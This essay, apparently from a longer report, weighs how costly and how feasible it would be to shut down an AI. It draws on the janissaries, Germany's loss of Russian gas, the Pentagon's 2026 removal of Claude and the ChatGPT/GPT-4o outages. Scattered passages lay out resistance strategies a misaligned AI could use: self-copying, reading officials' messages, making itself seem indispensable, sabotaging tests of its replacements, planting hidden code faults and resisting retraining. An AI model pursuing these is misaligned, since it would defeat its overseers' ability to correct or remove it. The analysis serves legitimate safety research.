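Once Mahmud had killed or scattered the janissaries in Istanbul, he could deal with the provinces one at a time, although Bosnia resisted for years. Unlike the janissaries, an AI could copy itself, and with copies in many countries it could keep running after losing its main data centre.

The janissaries were also no cleverer than the sultan, and Mahmud's slow preparation worked partly because they didn't understand it. Their officers signed the agreement that trapped them, and the corps rebelled when he was ready for it. An AI that could read officials' messages, or simply work out why they were strengthening the artillery, might have acted years earlier.

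The janissaries' trades won them allies among Istanbul's artisans and porters, but their trades and families also gave them a reason not to destroy the city. When fires spread there in 1808, many rebels left the fighting to save their relatives and property. An AI might not have family or work tying it to a place in this way.

Finally, Mahmud was not acting for humanity, or even for most of his subjects. The janissaries had often used their power selfishly, but they had also limited the sultan's. Şimşek finds that after 1826 no institution in the empire could effectively check him. His government taxed people heavily and forced tens of thousands of men into the new army, where they served until they deserted, became disabled or died.

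## Germany and Russian gas in 2022

In early 2022, economists published estimates of what Germany would lose without Russian gas. Deliveries stopped later that year, so comparing the estimates with what happened offers a rare chance to see how well people predict the harm from giving up something they rely on. Mahmud II, by contrast, destroyed the janissaries without knowing how losing them would affect him. The gas case is only an analogy for AI, since gas has no aims and cannot resist replacement.

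### Why a cut-off looked ruinous

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was getting about 55% of its gas from Russia, and gas met more than a quarter of its energy needs. Germany could replace Russian oil and coal fairly easily with supplies from other countries. Gas was harder to replace because it came through fixed pipelines and Germany had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship. Gazprom, Russia's gas monopoly, also controlled Germany's largest gas store and had kept it almost empty.

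Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, warned that cutting off Russian gas could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. The head of an industry-funded institute said up to three million more people could become unemployed. Some economists thought the cost would be bearable, but Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that "don't really work".

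Germany kept buying Russian gas. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) recounts that many observers also thought the government was holding back its support for Ukraine, partly for fear that Russia would cut supplies. So the belief that Germany could not do without Russian gas restrained the country before anyone had tested whether it was true.

### A forecast of 0.5% to 3%

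One of the forecasts Scholz dismissed was *What if?* by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), published on 7 March. *What if?* estimated that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would leave Germany's output 0.5% to 3% lower in the short run than it would otherwise have been. The University of Bonn put this at €100 to €1,000 per person per year, and noted that output had fallen by 4.5% in the pandemic year of 2020.

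The estimate depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily users switch to something else when an input becomes scarce and expensive. If the elasticity is 0, every unit of output needs a fixed amount of gas, so losing a fifth of the gas cuts output by a fifth, even if gas accounts for only 1% of spending. If the elasticity is 1, the same shortage cuts output by 0.2%.

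Let *g* be the fraction of the gas that remains, *α* the share of spending that went on gas beforehand, and *σ* the elasticity. If all workers and machines stay in use, output as a fraction of its earlier level is

*Y* = (*α* × *g*^(−*k*) + 1 − *α*)^(−1/*k*), where *k* = (1 − *σ*) / *σ*.

With *α* = 0.01, *σ* = 0.05 and a fifth of the gas gone, *k* is 19 and *Y* is 0.973, a loss of 2.7%. So even a very slight ability to switch removes most of the damage. But the loss rises steeply as the shortage grows:

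| Gas lost | Output lost, *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.05 | *σ* = 0.1 | *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 41% | 41% | 25% | 8% | 0.5% |

Bachmann and colleagues also used a more detailed model, with 40 countries and 30 industries, to see how a shortage would spread along supply chains. In that model, German firms can import products that take a lot of gas to make instead of the gas itself. Even if a glass furnace can't run without gas, its customers can still buy glass from abroad. Switching also gets easier with time. German industry couldn't convert its furnaces to oil overnight, but it did later convert some.

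The largest loss in their results was 2.3%. They rounded it up to 3% because the model left out some ways a shock spreads, such as people spending less and firms then cutting jobs.

### How other forecasts reached 12%

Krebs (2022), in *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports*, examined what would happen if Russian gas deliveries to Germany stopped in April or May 2022. Germany would lose 430 terawatt-hours (TWh) of gas a year and could replace only 140 TWh from other sources. Power stations and buildings could save 160 TWh of the remaining 290, so industry would have to cut its use by 130 TWh, or more than half.

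Krebs assumed that the factories that used the most gas could hardly switch to anything else, and estimated their lost production at 1.6% of national output. Other firms would then run short of chemicals and metals that they couldn't quickly import, which would multiply the loss by two to five. Weaker spending would cut output by another 2% to 4%. The estimated total loss was 5.2% to 12%, or 3.2% to 7% if other countries could supply more gas.

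Germany's trade union federation paid for an earlier version of this study, and a business association paid for another forecast, which put the loss at 12.7%. Most academic economists in an April survey expected a loss of no more than 5%. But a financial stake can't explain all the pessimism, because Germany's central bank published an estimated loss of 5.1%.

### What happened when the gas stopped

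In June 2022 Russia cut the flow through its main pipeline to Germany, Nord Stream 1, to 40% of capacity. It later cut the flow to about 20%, then stopped it completely at the end of August. Explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later.

Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its normal consumption. Moll and colleagues calculate that extra gas from other countries replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Norway supplied almost half of the extra gas, and most of the rest was LNG, which came mainly through Belgian, Dutch and French terminals because Germany's first terminal opened only in December. Germany also used 20% less gas than usual, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. The extra imports and reduced use together exceeded the loss, and the surplus went into storage. Mild weather explains less than 13% of the gas saved in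 2022.

Losing Russian gas was expensive for Germany. The wholesale price of gas rose from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of 2021 to a brief peak of more than €300 in August 2022. Gas rose from about 1% of national spending to about 4%.

The government paid part of households' gas bills. If a household had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year at 5 cents each and the price rose to 25 cents, its annual bill would go from €500 to €2,500. The government would credit it with the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80% of its past use, or €1,040. The credit didn't depend on how much gas the household currently used, so each kilowatt-hour it saved still cut the bill by 25 cents. The government announced up to €200 billion for this and other relief, about 5% of annual GDP, but spent much less.

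Hassan (2023) argues in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that good policy was essential because the forecast assumed users would face the real price of gas. A simple price cap would have weakened their reason to save gas.

Germany's output grew by almost 2% in 2022, shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stagnated for most of 2023. The exact loss from the cut-off is unknown because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown with Russian gas. But if the cut-off had reduced output by 12%, the economy would have grown by about 12% without it, which is far too high to be plausible. Output doesn't capture all of the harm, though. Real wages fell in 2022 by more than in any year since 1950, although the cut-off was only one cause of that year's inflation.

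BASF had warned that its giant plant at Ludwigshafen would have to shut down. By July 2022 it told investors that the plant could keep running on half its usual gas. The plant made much less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, and BASF brought in ammonia from its plants abroad and from other producers.

### The damage that lasted

By 2023, production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, glass and paper had fallen by almost 20%, while production in the rest of industry had fallen only slightly. Moll and colleagues take this as evidence that shortages did not spread along supply chains as pessimists had feared.

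Germany's energy-intensive industries have not recovered. Their output in March 2026 was still 15.2% below its February 2022 level, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall*, and it fell by another 1.7% in July 2026, according to Destatis' *Production in July 2026* (2026). Chemical Processing's *German energy intensive sectors face job losses amid rising costs* (2026) reports that these industries lost about 53,200 jobs, or 6.3%. Energy-intensive firms paid about €49 per megawatt-hour for gas in 2025, more than twice the 2019 price.

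Total industrial production was down 9.5% by March 2026. If the energy-intensive branches make up about a sixth of it, as they did in 2015, the rest of industry must have fallen by about 8%. So the gap that Moll and colleagues found in 2023 has narrowed considerably. Expensive energy may have gradually harmed other firms, but Clean Energy Wire's *German industry used less energy in 2025 amid high prices* (2026) also lists Chinese competition, American tariffs, the war in Iran, and high labour costs and taxes. The 2022 forecast covered only the first year, so it could be right about that year and still leave out much of the eventual cost.

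### How far the outcome vindicates the optimists

Moll and Schularick helped write the original forecast, so they were reviewing their own work. In a comment on the review by Moll and colleagues, the economist James Hamilton objects that the simple formula rules out a recession by assuming that all workers and machines stay in use. But he agrees that knock-on losses from idle workers and machines stayed small in 2022, partly because people could save gas by turning down the heating without cutting their other spending.

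Hamilton also thinks Germany coped mainly because it did not have to adjust alone. It had been re-exporting much of its imported gas. When its pipeline imports fell by about 6 billion cubic metres a month, it exported far less, so its net imports fell by only about 2 billion. Other Europeans cut their consumption too, and high European prices drew in LNG that would have gone to other parts of the world.

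Another objection is that the worst forecasts assumed a sudden stop in spring, whereas Germany had until the end of August to fill its stores. Moll and colleagues reply that Germany bought about 100 TWh of Russian gas from April to August and still had 160 TWh in storage when winter ended. Without the Russian gas, it would have had 60 TWh left, a quarter of its storage capacity. This is persuasive evidence that Germany would not have run out, but much weaker evidence about lost output, because an earlier stop would probably have raised prices sooner and further.

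The forecast of a 12% loss was never tested because the conditions it assumed never occurred. Krebs had acknowledged by July that a severe shortage was less likely than it had been in April. But Krebs clearly underestimated new supplies, expecting 140 TWh in a year when Germany found roughly 260 TWh in nine months. Without these supplies, Germany would have had to save the whole 41% itself. According to the formula, with an elasticity of 0.05, that would have reduced its output by 25%, compared with 2.7% for the 20% it did save.

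### Why the warnings were too high

The government mainly asked companies that used or sold the gas what a cut-off would do. These companies knew their own factories well but knew less about what their customers could buy elsewhere. Their large investments also relied on cheap Russian gas, so they would bear an unusually large share of the cost of losing it. Unions worried about jobs and supported the companies.

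The high estimates could influence policy even if officials didn't believe them. An economic adviser to Scholz said nobody could know whether the loss would be 2% or 10%, so the government was taking a middle course. Under the break-even rule, a government that believes a shutdown will cost 12% of output when the true cost is 2% will require a chance of disaster six times as high before acting. Companies that sell AI or have built their business on it would have similar reasons to exaggerate the cost of shutting it down, and officials would probably ask them for estimates first.

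### One AI model compared with AI as a whole

Germany replaced most of its Russian gas with gas from other sellers. A customer who distrusts one AI model can likewise switch to another if competitors sell good alternatives, and the Pentagon chose to change suppliers in 2026. Norwegian gas could be used in place of Russian gas without modification, but a new model may need testing and changes to the software around it. Competitors would also need enough spare computing power to serve everyone who switched at once, or prices would soar as they did for LNG. Switching suppliers would not help if people distrusted AI as a whole.

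Germany gained time by filling its gas storage in advance. Nobody can stockpile AI work in the same way, because much of it responds to events that haven't happened yet. A company could keep an older model ready to run, which would help if only its current model were suspect. If all AI were suspect, the company would need to have people and older machinery in reserve instead.

A government could subsidise customers whether they had to switch AI models or all AI stopped. Subsidies would be very useful for switching, because customers could buy access to another model. If all AI stopped, the government could share out the losses more fairly, but it couldn't quickly hire the millions of skilled workers needed, because they would never have been trained.

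AI as a whole might also become a much larger part of the economy than gas. If AI accounted for 10% of spending, losing a fifth of it at an elasticity of 0.05 would reduce output by about 10%, nearly four times the loss from the same shortage of gas. A complete shutdown would be far worse. For any elasticity of 1 or less, the formula gives zero output once an input disappears. This result is too extreme to be a forecast, but it means that Germany's success in using a fifth less gas is poor evidence that people could manage with no AI.

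Russia, not Germany, ended Russian gas deliveries to Germany in 2022. Germans then discovered that they could cope without the gas, so Russia lost most of its leverage over them. A misaligned AI that relied on people's fear of losing it would do better to keep working, so that they never found out how well they could manage without it.

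## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026, the American government ordered its armed forces to stop using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. They took a little over seven months to do so, during a war in which they were using it. Unlike the supplier that cut off Germany's gas, Anthropic still wanted to sell to the Pentagon. This is the closest real case to a military giving up an AI it relied on. However, the government objected to the company and its terms, not to a model pursuing its own aims.

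### How Claude reached classified systems

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 through Palantir, which sells data software to governments, and Amazon's cloud business. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that Claude was the first of the most advanced AI models to run on classified government networks. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes it as the main AI on the Pentagon's classified networks and as deeply integrated into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's control platform for classified operations. Claude sorted and analysed intelligence in Maven.

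The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic supplied the model but did not run it. It could not see what military users typed, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Gazprom could leave Germany short of gas by closing a valve, but Anthropic could not cut off the copies of Claude the Pentagon already had, so the Pentagon could keep using them while it looked for a replacement.

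### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for the whole department. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead of its own list of restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

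Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not resolve its concerns.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief negotiator, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses, and that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing", as quoted in Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official made the more practical objection that it was often unclear what would count as surveillance or autonomy, and that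 the Pentagon could not negotiate every case with a supplier or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking a task. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception.

The two sides disagreed less about the uses themselves than about who should decide unclear cases. A commander can't wait for a company's decision during an attack, but a manufacturer that expects its product to fail at a task has good reason not to sell it for that task.

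The official who spoke to Axios also said that if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, "there'll have to be an orderly replacement". So the Pentagon knew nearly two weeks before the break that it could not simply switch Claude off.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

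The second threat shows an effect of dependence that the break-even rule leaves out. People who badly need something but object to part of it can try to change it instead of tolerating it or giving it up. With a misaligned AI, that would mean retraining, and people would have more reason to attempt retraining if the AI were indispensable. An AI that cared about its present goals might resist this as strongly as a shutdown.

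### An order with a six-month delay

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar users six months. He wrote that the government didn't need Anthropic, and in the same post threatened it with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

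Other agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's staffing, blocked Claude on the day of the order. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". All these agencies received the order on the same day, so the difference between about a week and seven months roughly shows how much more the Pentagon depended on Claude. Some of the difference must also come from the slower approval of new software for classified networks.

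Under the break-even rule, officials should keep a suspect system for another month only if its work that month is worth more than the expected harm. If a month without Claude would have done 1 unit of harm and sabotage would have done 100, they should have kept it only if they thought the chance of sabotage was below 1% a month. Since they delayed the removal, they must have thought either that sabotage was very unlikely or that losing Claude suddenly would be very damaging.

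Anthropic made a similar point in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by banning contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to supply it for up to six more months. The argument has some merit, but a government can reasonably keep using a tool it distrusts until the replacement works, especially in a war.

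### Claude in the Iran war

The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the order. Tech Times reported that Claude was built into systems that the armed forces used for classified operations, including recent strikes.

On 17 March the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's products in its Iran operations. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Hegseth had told Amodei that there were many other suppliers. Both statements could be true, because other companies sold comparable models but the Pentagon had not yet installed them where it used Claude. Replacement models make shutting down an AI less disruptive only once they are working in the systems that used it.

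The war made Claude harder to remove, but it also made judges less willing to interfere with the removal. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. In the order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges noted that the Pentagon had been using Claude in military operations. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war.

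### Finding replacements

The Pentagon began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early March, within days of the formal designation. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, describes a trial to find out which models 25 of the department's "power users" preferred. By mid-March the Pentagon was preparing to use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. Amazon had also helped bring Claude into classified networks, so the process was at least partly familiar.

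The Marine Corps decided early not to use Claude in Maven. Colonel Arlon Smith said so on 20 March in an interview, which Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Maven and Claude came from different companies, so a military service could reject Claude and keep Maven.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) does not specify whether Michael was counting systems, users or tasks. If the Pentagon moved the easiest work first, the remaining work may have been the hardest to move.

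The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. iNews24, a South Korean news site that summarised the BBC report, says the Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August but was late because so many systems contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months, but the end of August was only about five weeks before the BBC's report.

| Date in 2026 | Stage of the removal | Days since the order |
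|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude | 0 |
| 17 March | More than a month still needed before the move can start | 18 |
| 1 September | The Pentagon's own 180-day deadline | 186 |
| 10 September | About 90% moved, according to Michael | 195 |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that use has ended | 220 |

Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", and by his account other systems changed later. If he is right, the Pentagon took only a few months, in wartime, to replace Claude in a system that relied on it heavily, and the delay came from those other systems. But Michael had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and had an interest in presenting the removal as quick and painless. On 8 June, Tech Times still treated the speed of the change as an open question because Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven.

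### What officials thought of the new models

Michael said the change had "been great". He said military users of Maven who had tried newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT liked them much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. He also admitted that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", because troops would have been stuck with an inferior tool if that model had fallen behind its competitors. The Pentagon now wants several suppliers because the leading model can change from month to month.

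That comparison may be unfair to Claude. Users were comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with whichever version of Claude the Pentagon still had. Because AI models improve quickly, some of the gain may have come from having a more recent model, which Anthropic could also have supplied.

Another official was less impressed with the government's AI in general. This official pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems, but blamed the platform, GenAI.mil, more than the models. It could not connect to an email inbox or let the official build agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The complaint therefore suggests that how an organisation sets up an AI can matter more than which one it buys, and is poor evidence that the replacements were worse than Claude.

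Companies outside the Pentagon bore much of the cost of the switch. Technology trade associations told the California court that the order had ended contracts and disrupted their members' work. Some members had to redesign products they sold to the government. Others had already used Claude in making products and did not know whether the ban covered those products. Anthropic expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full restrictions stayed in force. The officials who ordered the removal bore little of this cost, so they had less reason to hesitate than someone who had to weigh all of it.

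Work that Claude has already done is also harder to remove than Claude. If a contractor used a model to write software, the code stays in place when the contractor switches to another model. This may be harmless if the old model was trustworthy, but a misaligned model could have hidden faults in the code that people would still have to find after removing the model.

### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. On 26 March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures, and on 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The government had originally warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By August it no longer relied on the claim that the company had secret access,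 and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk once the company refused to allow the disputed uses, and rejected its claim of retaliation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges also cited times when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

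This fear applies even if Anthropic has no remote access to Claude, so the California finding doesn't rule it out. The California order describes one case of refusals, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into limits on a public health task. But the agency was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former officials, including the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, supported the request and warned that the ruling threatened every defence contractor. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

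The administration was not united either. In early September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

But neither court could have made the Pentagon keep using Claude. The California order states that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The lawsuits were about whether it could also label Anthropic a risk and stop contractors from using Claude, so Anthropic's legal rights might protect only its reputation and its other customers. According to MeriTalk, after the first rulings in the spring, contractors could still use Claude in work that was not for the Pentagon.

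### Why Claude could be replaced

Dependence delayed Claude's removal by months but did not prevent it. Dependence also did not deter Hegseth from threatening to remove Claude, even though officials already knew they would need time to find a replacement.

The main reason is that three other companies sold models good enough to do the work, so the Pentagon never had to choose between Claude and no AI. Once it had installed the new models, it would lose little by removing the old one, as in the row of the break-even table where a substitute is ready. The threat it acted on was also modest compared with a misaligned AI trying to take power. If a government will replace its main military AI over contract terms, it should be even more willing to replace one it believes is trying to seize control, if it has an equally good substitute.

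This inference is limited because the Pentagon may not have weighed the drawbacks and dangers carefully. The California court concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and an angry government might accept drawbacks that a calmer one would not. The appeals court instead saw the decision as a reasonable response to a supplier that refused an essential term.

A model that was clearly better than every rival might have been harder to remove. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it offered to selected users for finding security flaws. The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency began deploying it that month, even though the Defense Department, which the agency is part of, had just told its staff to remove all Anthropic products. White House officials also met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. So the government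 still wanted Anthropic's help where it thought the company had something special.

Switching also helped only because the Pentagon distrusted just one supplier. At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But ChatGPT and Grok are also black boxes, so if the danger were unpredictability, the Pentagon would have spent seven months replacing Claude with several models that had the same fault.

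### The armed forces ended up with more AI

The Pentagon never tried to work without AI. When Hegseth announced the break, he promised "a seamless transition to a better and more patriotic service". By September the Pentagon had models from several companies, and one official had told staff to run all work through AI before submitting it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that armed forces will find it hard to withdraw from AI while their rivals keep it. The Pentagon's removal of Claude is consistent with that prediction but doesn't test it, because nobody proposed that the Pentagon stop using AI. The case shows how quickly a military can change models when it has others to choose from, but it gives almost no information about how well that military could fight if it distrusted all of them.

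Having several suppliers may even deepen dependence on AI as a whole. A commander who relies on one model has a reason to keep people trained to work without it, since it might fail or its maker might withdraw it. With three models, losing one is a small problem, and keeping people trained looks like a waste of money. Although the Pentagon would then be safer from a dispute with any single company, it would be less prepared for a fault that affected all the models.

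### Seven months' notice

Claude did not resist its removal, and Anthropic resisted only in court and in public. The company repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, even before the break. It had other customers to retain and expected to keep doing business in the United States whatever the courts decided.

A misaligned AI in the same position would have learned from the news that people planned to remove it within six months. It would have kept its access to important systems throughout, while officials openly tested the models that would replace it. If it was helping with those tests, it might have made those models look worse. The janissaries had a similar warning, because Selim III's new regiments drilled in public for years.

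Some features of the Pentagon's systems would have made such resistance harder. The copies of Claude it used could not learn or change by themselves, and the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, which would make it difficult for a model to copy itself elsewhere. These protections would be weaker against an AI given broad powers to act by itself across many systems.

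If officials feared resistance, they could prepare the replacement in secret, as Mahmud II largely did. Secrecy would be difficult with software that hundreds of contractors use, and close to impossible if the suspect AI could read their messages. Officials could instead remove the AI as soon as they distrusted it and go without a replacement until one was ready. In March 2026, the Pentagon would have had to do that during a war, at least a month before it expected to start moving to a replacement.

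## Three times people lost access to an AI: Italy in 2023, GPT-4o in 2025, and the outages of September 2026

The Pentagon kept using Claude until other models were ready, so its experience doesn't show what happens when people lose an AI overnight. Civilian users have experienced this on a small scale. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, and three of the largest AI services failed at overlapping times on 3 September 2026. None of these events was a response to an AI seeking power, but each gives some evidence about how much harm a shutdown would do and who would resist it.

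### Italy blocks ChatGPT for four weeks

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT because OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. The block began the next day. The authority lifted it in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, points out that the regulator gave no warning and was not reacting to ChatGPT's economic effects. The block was therefore the likely cause of any sudden change in Italians' work that did not also occur elsewhere in Europe.

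Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, looked for such a change on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, subtracting the change in activity abroad from the change in Italy. For example, if activity fell by 5% in Italy and rose by 2% abroad, they would attribute a fall of about 7% to the block.

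The result that drew attention was a fall in releases, which are finished versions of a program that anyone can download. On a normal day, about 24 in every 1,000 users who listed an employer or other organisation published one. On the first two working days of the block, the figure for Italians was 12 lower, a fall of about half. The difference disappeared over the next three working days.

Italians had meanwhile looked for ways to get around the block. Google's index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide the country a user is in, rose 52 points on its 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers lost time finding a workaround and then returned to normal.

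The evidence for the 50% fall was weak. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in two groups of users, and only releases by users with an affiliation fell significantly. If the eight tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and follows them for the first four working days of the block. Overall output did not change. Italian users were about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. But less experienced users did slightly more work than expected, and project owners accepted more of it. One explanation is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers at the time, which beginners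 failed to spot. Kreitmeir and Raschky can't rule out that ChatGPT had been distracting them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Code* that four days is a short time in software development. They studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. They measured productivity by counting new projects and changes to code, and found that Italians were 6.4% less productive without ChatGPT. Italians also took up fewer new programming languages. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Both results could be right, because the beginners' gain in the earlier study was already shrinking after two days.

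A loss of 6.4% for four weeks is about 0.5% of a year's programming. That is very small, but the conditions made ChatGPT unusually easy to do without. It was four months old, so every programmer with more than a few months' experience had recently worked without it. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available, as did Claude and Google's Bard. The figure therefore measures how useful one new product was to people who still had their old skills and several substitutes.

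Investors reacted more strongly than programmers did. During the block, shares in the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse than those of similar European firms, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper by Bertomeu and colleagues. That gap is too large to be the cost of four weeks without ChatGPT. If a firm's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing a whole month's profit would reduce their value by only about 0.6%. Investors must have feared a much longer ban or further restrictions, unless something else was hurting the same firms.

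The workarounds would matter more in a shutdown meant to stop a dangerous AI. Every Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN made the block less disruptive but also less effective, which lowers both *C* and *q* in the break-even rule. A government that blocks access to a model running abroad has this problem. A developer that switches off its own servers doesn't, because a VPN can't reach a model that isn't running.

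### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o and brings it back

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's standard model from May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying customers wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and preferred the way GPT-4o talked.

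The protesters had lost very little economically. They still had GPT-5, which OpenAI considered better, and they could have gone to a competitor. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. One user had named a companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". Another said that losing the model without notice was a huge blow to a creative business.

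The way OpenAI made the change also mattered. Of the posts that described it as forced or imposed, 52% included demands for rights such as a choice of model, compared with 15% of posts that made little or no mention of lost choice. Only 31 posts described the change as forced or imposed, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

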